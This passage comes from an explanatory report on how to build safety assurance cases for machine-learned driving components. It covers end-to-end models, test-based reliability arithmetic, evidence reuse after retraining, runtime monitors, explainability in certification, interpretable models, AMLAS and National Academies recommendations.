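An end-to-end driving model uses one network to turn sensor data into a planned path or steering, so it may have no separate label for a school bus or predicted path for a pedestrian. If such a model had driven in Tempe, the record might have contained only the images and a path that continued straight ahead. Engineers could still have replayed the scene, removed the bicycle or improved the light, and found the conditions in which the car stopped. But they would have had no sequence of labels to examine, and no written rule about earlier positions that they could correct.

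An end-to-end model would also be harder to fix. Waymo could add a rule because its system made a separate decision about clearing the road. The maker of an end-to-end model would have to retrain it, which could have side effects elsewhere, or add conventional software that overrides it near school buses. That software would need its own way of detecting the bus and its signals.

These reasons support the recommendation by Salay and colleagues to discourage end-to-end learning in safety functions. Still, many models described as end-to-end, such as GTRS, have some intermediate outputs. Developers can also train a model to list the objects it detects or explain its actions in words, which would let a manufacturer answer at least part of a request like NHTSA's.

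Such additional outputs may not be as useful as evidence. In Waymo's account, the conclusion that the car was blocking a bus led directly to the decision to drive on. In an end-to-end model, the path could be independent of the object list, much as ORION's explanations matched its actions without influencing them. The list might include the school bus even though the part of the network that plans the path did not use that information.

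A manufacturer can reduce this problem by designing the model so that it must calculate the path from the recorded outputs, though this may limit what the model can learn. Otherwise, investigators need to test the connection. They could change the internal values that represent the bus's signals from "active" to "inactive", keep everything else the same, and check whether the planned path changes.

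## Whether an assurance case can do without analysable components

An assurance case must remain defensible after the system has failed. If a car with the pedestrian detector hits somebody at dusk, the owner of the case, usually the manufacturer, must explain to an assessor what went wrong, why the correction fixes it and which earlier evidence is still valid. The owner could explain all three for the braking program with the wrong constant by pointing to the faulty line of code, but may have little to offer for the detector except more testing.

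### Testing for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000

Suppose the manufacturer wants to claim that the car fails to brake on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. A demand is one occasion on which somebody is ahead and the car should brake. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n demands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% at the claimed limit:

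(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

If one failure occurs during the test, the probability of zero or one failures must be at most 5%, which raises n to about 47,400.

A system that is better than claimed can easily fail such a test. A car that misses 1 in 20,000 demands has half the claimed failure rate, but its chance of getting through 30,000 demands without a failure is only e^(−1.5), or 22%.

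Testing alone cannot practically show that a system meets stricter targets. The National Academies give an error rate of 10⁻⁹ as a common baseline for safety-critical systems, compared with about 3% for a leading image classifier on a standard benchmark. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ through testing would take about three billion failure-free demands, or 95 years at one per second.

The calculation also assumes that demands are independent. At 20 images a second, 30,000 images are 25 minutes of driving, and many of them show the same person. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, report that one video-tracking system failed to detect 24% of objects in individual images and mostly lost 22% of objects over their whole appearance. If misses were independent from image to image, the system would rarely lose an object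 for long. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops more cautious claims for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent.

The other assumption is that conditions of use stay the same. Suppose wheelchair users at dusk make up 1 in 10,000 demands, and the detector misses a quarter of them but nobody else. The overall failure rate is 1 in 40,000, so the claim is true. Near a rehabilitation clinic, where they might make up 1 in 100 demands, the same network would fail on 1 in 400. For this reason, *CUBICS* (2026) describes Bayesian methods that let the failure rate vary with the environment. These methods help only if somebody has identified the conditions that affect it.

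### What still counts after retraining

When the manufacturer corrects the braking threshold from 20 to 30 metres, an engineer can show that the program behaves differently only between those distances, so earlier tests at other distances remain valid. Retraining the detector changes all its weights and can introduce new misses, so testing must start over unless the manufacturer can show that the change in behaviour is limited to certain inputs.

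Bloomfield and colleagues likewise argue that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. For learned components, they think reusing data from earlier versions is probably infeasible "due to the lack of explainability". This is the most direct link between analysability and assurance, because a manufacturer that cannot explain a change will struggle to rely on evidence gathered before it.

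Starting again may not take long if the manufacturer recorded all 30,000 demands, because it can run the new network on the recordings. However, recorded images do not show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. The recordings also stop being a fair test once developers have used them to choose or improve the network.

A manufacturer can also leave the network frozen and add a radar that can trigger braking on its own. The car then still brakes whenever it would have before, and sometimes when it would not have. The earlier failure-free demands therefore still support the claim about missed braking, and only the claim about needless braking requires new evidence. The manufacturer can keep most of the assurance case without knowing why the network missed the wheelchair user.

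*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a statistical compromise between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. Earlier driving receives partial credit, based on how confident an assessor is that the new situation is no worse than the old one. In the paper's example, at 90% confidence, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 new summer ones. The benefit levels off as more winter driving is added.

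Their example changes the season but not the car, and they leave software updates to future work. For a retrained detector, the assessor would need a reason to be 90% confident that the new network is no worse than the old one. Knowing what the retraining changed would be a good reason, but the manufacturer doesn't know that.

### Testing, monitors and limits on use

Some engineers think the case can rest on the safeguards around an opaque component. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, argue that nobody can validate a large network perfectly before release, so developers should check its observable behaviour against precise rules while it runs. If the network breaks a rule, the car slows down, stops or switches to a simpler controller. Their best argument is that people can write, verify and correct these rules by conventional methods, whatever happens inside the network.

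Researchers tested a monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor's main rule was that anything classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres must keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult scenarios, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without warning of its own, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In 100 ordinary scenarios the monitor raised no false alarms, which puts the true false-alarm rate at no more than 3.6%, with 95% confidence.

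A monitor can greatly reduce the testing burden on the network. If the network fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the monitor misses 2 in 31 failures, the combination fails on about 1 in 15,500 demands. But 31 failures are a small sample. By the same kind of confidence calculation, the monitor could miss up to about 21% of failures. The combination would then fail on about 1 in 4,700 demands, which is worse than the target of 1 in 10,000.

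The objection to this position is that people can write rules only for failures they foresee. In both missed cases, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against such mistakes, but applying it requires knowing whether the object is truly a pedestrian, which the car cannot know without another source of information. The main rule would probably not have helped at dusk either, because it applies only to people the network has already classified as pedestrians, and the wheelchair user's score never passed 0.50.

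A second sensor would avoid this difficulty if it failed independently. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote among five independent sensors, each right 90% of the time, would be right 99.1% of the time. They warn that all the sensors may miss an object absent from the training data, so this approach still needs a dependent failure analysis like the one in ISO 26262.

Limits on use have a similar weakness. The manufacturer could easily justify switching the function off at dusk once the accident had happened, but setting that limit beforehand would have required somebody to know that dusk was a problem.

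### Explanations as supporting evidence

Others want the assurance case to include explanations as well as test results. A National Academies committee gives the best argument for this. A network can score well by relying on an accidental cue that is present in both the training and the test data, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal it. The committee therefore calls for an explanation capability that shows engineers which inputs or parts of an image were responsible for a prediction. It also recommends tests that alter backgrounds or irrelevant inputs, which can reveal such cues without any explanation method.

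*Explainable AI* (2026) adds that explanations matter most for rare, severe events, where small early signs can greatly affect safety and test data are scarce. It also raises the objection that nobody would need to understand a perfect model, because it would never fail. This is true but of little practical use, since an assurance case has to cover models that do fail.

According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), ISO 21448 already recommends analysing the interpretability of learned software to show that its decisions use relevant data. A manufacturer could make this a pass/fail criterion. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes building explanations into the clinical safety process of England's health service, but leaves the accuracy and stability of those explanations to future research.

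That gap is also the main objection to this position. An incorrect explanation may be worse than none, because it can persuade an assessor to accept a component that relies on the wrong cue.

### What certification experts told Fresz and colleagues

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024. All came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and had worked or published on AI certification or explainable AI (XAI). The researchers recruited them through their own networks and rated each expert's expertise in both fields.

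The experts agreed that explainability matters, and several had used explanation methods successfully to find errors, check whether a model was plausible or understand data better. They disagreed about certification:

| | Smaller role for explanations | Larger role for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| View | Explanations will have little influence on certification | Explanations should be part of certification |
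| Reason | Performance thresholds already exist, and explanations of complex systems are not robust or complete enough | Certification aims to prevent harmful defects, and explanations have helped find them |
| Limit they accept | Explanations may still help developers | They are a small piece of evidence beside testing, formal verification and human inspectors |

Almost all the experts thought that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. Some also said that developers often use SHAP because it is free and easy to apply, even though they doubt its reliability.

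Two experts raised the more serious difficulty that explanations offered as evidence can be wrong even when the manufacturer is honest. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but generally assume that the evidence is correct. Either manufacturers would have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or certifiers would have to learn to check how the explanations were produced.

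Another expert pointed out that ordinary testing depends on the "uniformity hypothesis", the assumption that one test can represent a class of similar inputs. In the braking program, a test at 25 metres can represent every distance between 20 and 30 metres because the same comparison decides the result. Engineers cannot easily define such classes for images, so detecting one person at dusk is little evidence that the network will detect the next. This is a good reason to want some understanding of the network even when the assurance case rests mainly on testing.

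Another suggestion was that certification might have to become more utilitarian and accept an AI system if it would reduce the total number of injuries. That would make performance evidence more important but give manufacturers less reason to explain any particular injury.

The sample is small and regional, and the interviews are almost three years old. Fresz and colleagues expect that more interviews with similar experts would not have changed the main opinions. Later surveys of assessors seem to be scarce. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) describes a study in which people with at least two years' experience of AI projects thought aloud while working through a scenario about a Daimler Truck driver-assistance feature. The study concerns how developers write requirements, and its data had not yet been analysed.

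An assessor could also test the people responsible for the case, without relying on an explanation method. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes testing whether these people can explain, predict and challenge the system's behaviour. After the dusk accident, engineers might have to predict which of 100 new scenes the retrained detector will miss before anyone runs it on them. The proposal comes from one worked example, which shows that such tests are plausible but not that they improve safety decisions.

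### Models that are interpretable by design

A third group would avoid opaque models in high-stakes functions. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that developers should build more interpretable deep learning models for such uses. Some of the experts in the interviews also favoured simple, interpretable models wherever possible, and some considered AI inappropriate for high-risk applications.

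The best argument for analysable components is that people can read the model directly, so they do not have to trust a separate explanation. If a small decision tree makes a mistake, an engineer can find the branch responsible, change it and show which other cases go through it. The engineer could then answer all three questions after a failure, and much of the earlier evidence would still be valid.

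Some tasks seem to need large networks. A short list of readable rules can determine when to brake for an object at a known distance, but nobody has a complete set of rules for recognising a person in an image. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) describes "pedestrian" as a concept that nobody can fully specify.

Neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, is a possible compromise. New Lines Institute's *Making machine learning safe for the world* calls on the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in such systems for safety-critical use. These systems could make decisions after perception much easier to trace. But if a neural network still turns the image into "person" or "no person", the miss at dusk would happen in that network, which remains hard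 to analyse.

The view that an assurance case can do without analysable components is most convincing for functions that do not need complex perception, such as braking for any obstacle, or for functions where another sensor can replace that perception.

### Where AMLAS asks for reasons

AMLAS, the University of York's guide, shows how these kinds of evidence fit into an actual case. It has six stages, each with a template argument that developers complete for their own component. Paterson and colleagues report that others have applied it to emergency braking for pedestrians, among other uses. The first stage defines the component's role and safety requirements, and the other five combine evidence and reasons as follows:

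| Stage | Evidence | Reasons developers must give |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Requirements | Reviews or simulations of the performance and robustness requirements | Why these requirements capture what the system needs for safety |
| 3. Data | Checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | Why the data requirements are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | Results on internal test data | Why they chose this type of model and training |
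| 5. Verification | Tests on new data, and formal proofs where feasible | Why the test data and methods are sufficient |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and plans for monitoring | Why differences from the development setup do not reduce safety |

The reasons mostly concern people's decisions, and an investigator could use the records of them. None of the templates requires an explanation of an individual wrong output. Stage 4 mentions interpretability only as one of the wider factors that developers may consider, provided that it does not compromise safety.

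AMLAS comes closest to requiring developers to find causes when verification shows that the component breaks a requirement. Developers then analyse the conditions in which this happens, and may change the robustness requirements and collect more data. They might find that the detector fails with wheelchair users at dusk, which is a triggering condition in Burton's causal model. They could then add images and retrain without establishing the root cause.

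Performance evidence can be enough to show that a requirement is met. In the main example, a detector of stop signs must reach a mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines how many signs it finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates them. Developers increase simulated fog until the score drops below the limit, which shows how much fog the detector can tolerate but not why it fails. They then argue that the detector is robust if normal operation never brings that much fog.

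Under AMLAS, verification data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, so the failure rate on those data is not the rate in ordinary traffic. A manufacturer would need a separate set of representative demands to support the claim of 1 in 10,000.

Priyadershi and colleagues count AMLAS among the texts that explicitly or implicitly require explanatory evidence, though in the 2025 version the requirement seems implicit at most. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also observe that AMLAS lacks detailed guidance on writing safety requirements for learned components, assessing them and demonstrating their traceability. Hawkins helped to develop AMLAS, so this criticism comes partly from an insider.

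AMLAS requires monitoring after release and applies its deployment stage again to each update. Monitoring of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed that it correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the tissue, a hazard the designers had not considered. The team then reconsidered its hazard analysis. An assurance case can thus change after an unexpected result, but AMLAS does not include a way to calculate how much earlier test evidence remains valid after an update.

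### What the National Academies find missing

The National Academies committee expects learned components to remain imperfect, and wants systems to compensate with fault detection and other sensors. Here it agrees with the engineers who rely on monitors, but it also lists tracing failures to their causes among four capabilities that learned components still need. The others are measuring uncertainty for each input, recognising inputs outside the component's competence, and remaining accurate when inputs vary.

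The committee defines tracing as following an output error back to the relevant training data or to use outside the intended conditions. For the dusk accident, knowing which of these was the cause would help the manufacturer decide whether to correct the data or restrict the function. The definition leaves out other possible causes, such as a training process that favoured common cases.

Explanation methods and methods for finding influential training examples were not ready for routine use at the end of 2024, when the National Academies committee stopped collecting evidence. The committee compares them to debuggers for data, but considers them too labour-intensive. It calls for versions that work at larger scale, and for practical ways to prevent or detect reliance on accidental cues. Formal verification is not a ready substitute either, since the leading methods work on networks far smaller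 than current perception models.

Some assumptions cannot be tested before release. For instance, a component that recognises unfamiliar objects may work well on every unfamiliar object in the test set and still miss a kind that was not in it. The committee therefore wants manufacturers to demonstrate safety before wide use and to keep checking it afterwards.

The National Academies also want manufacturers to report crashes and near misses to an independent body, as in civil aviation. That body would analyse the causes, and further rules would require upgrades that eliminate those causes.
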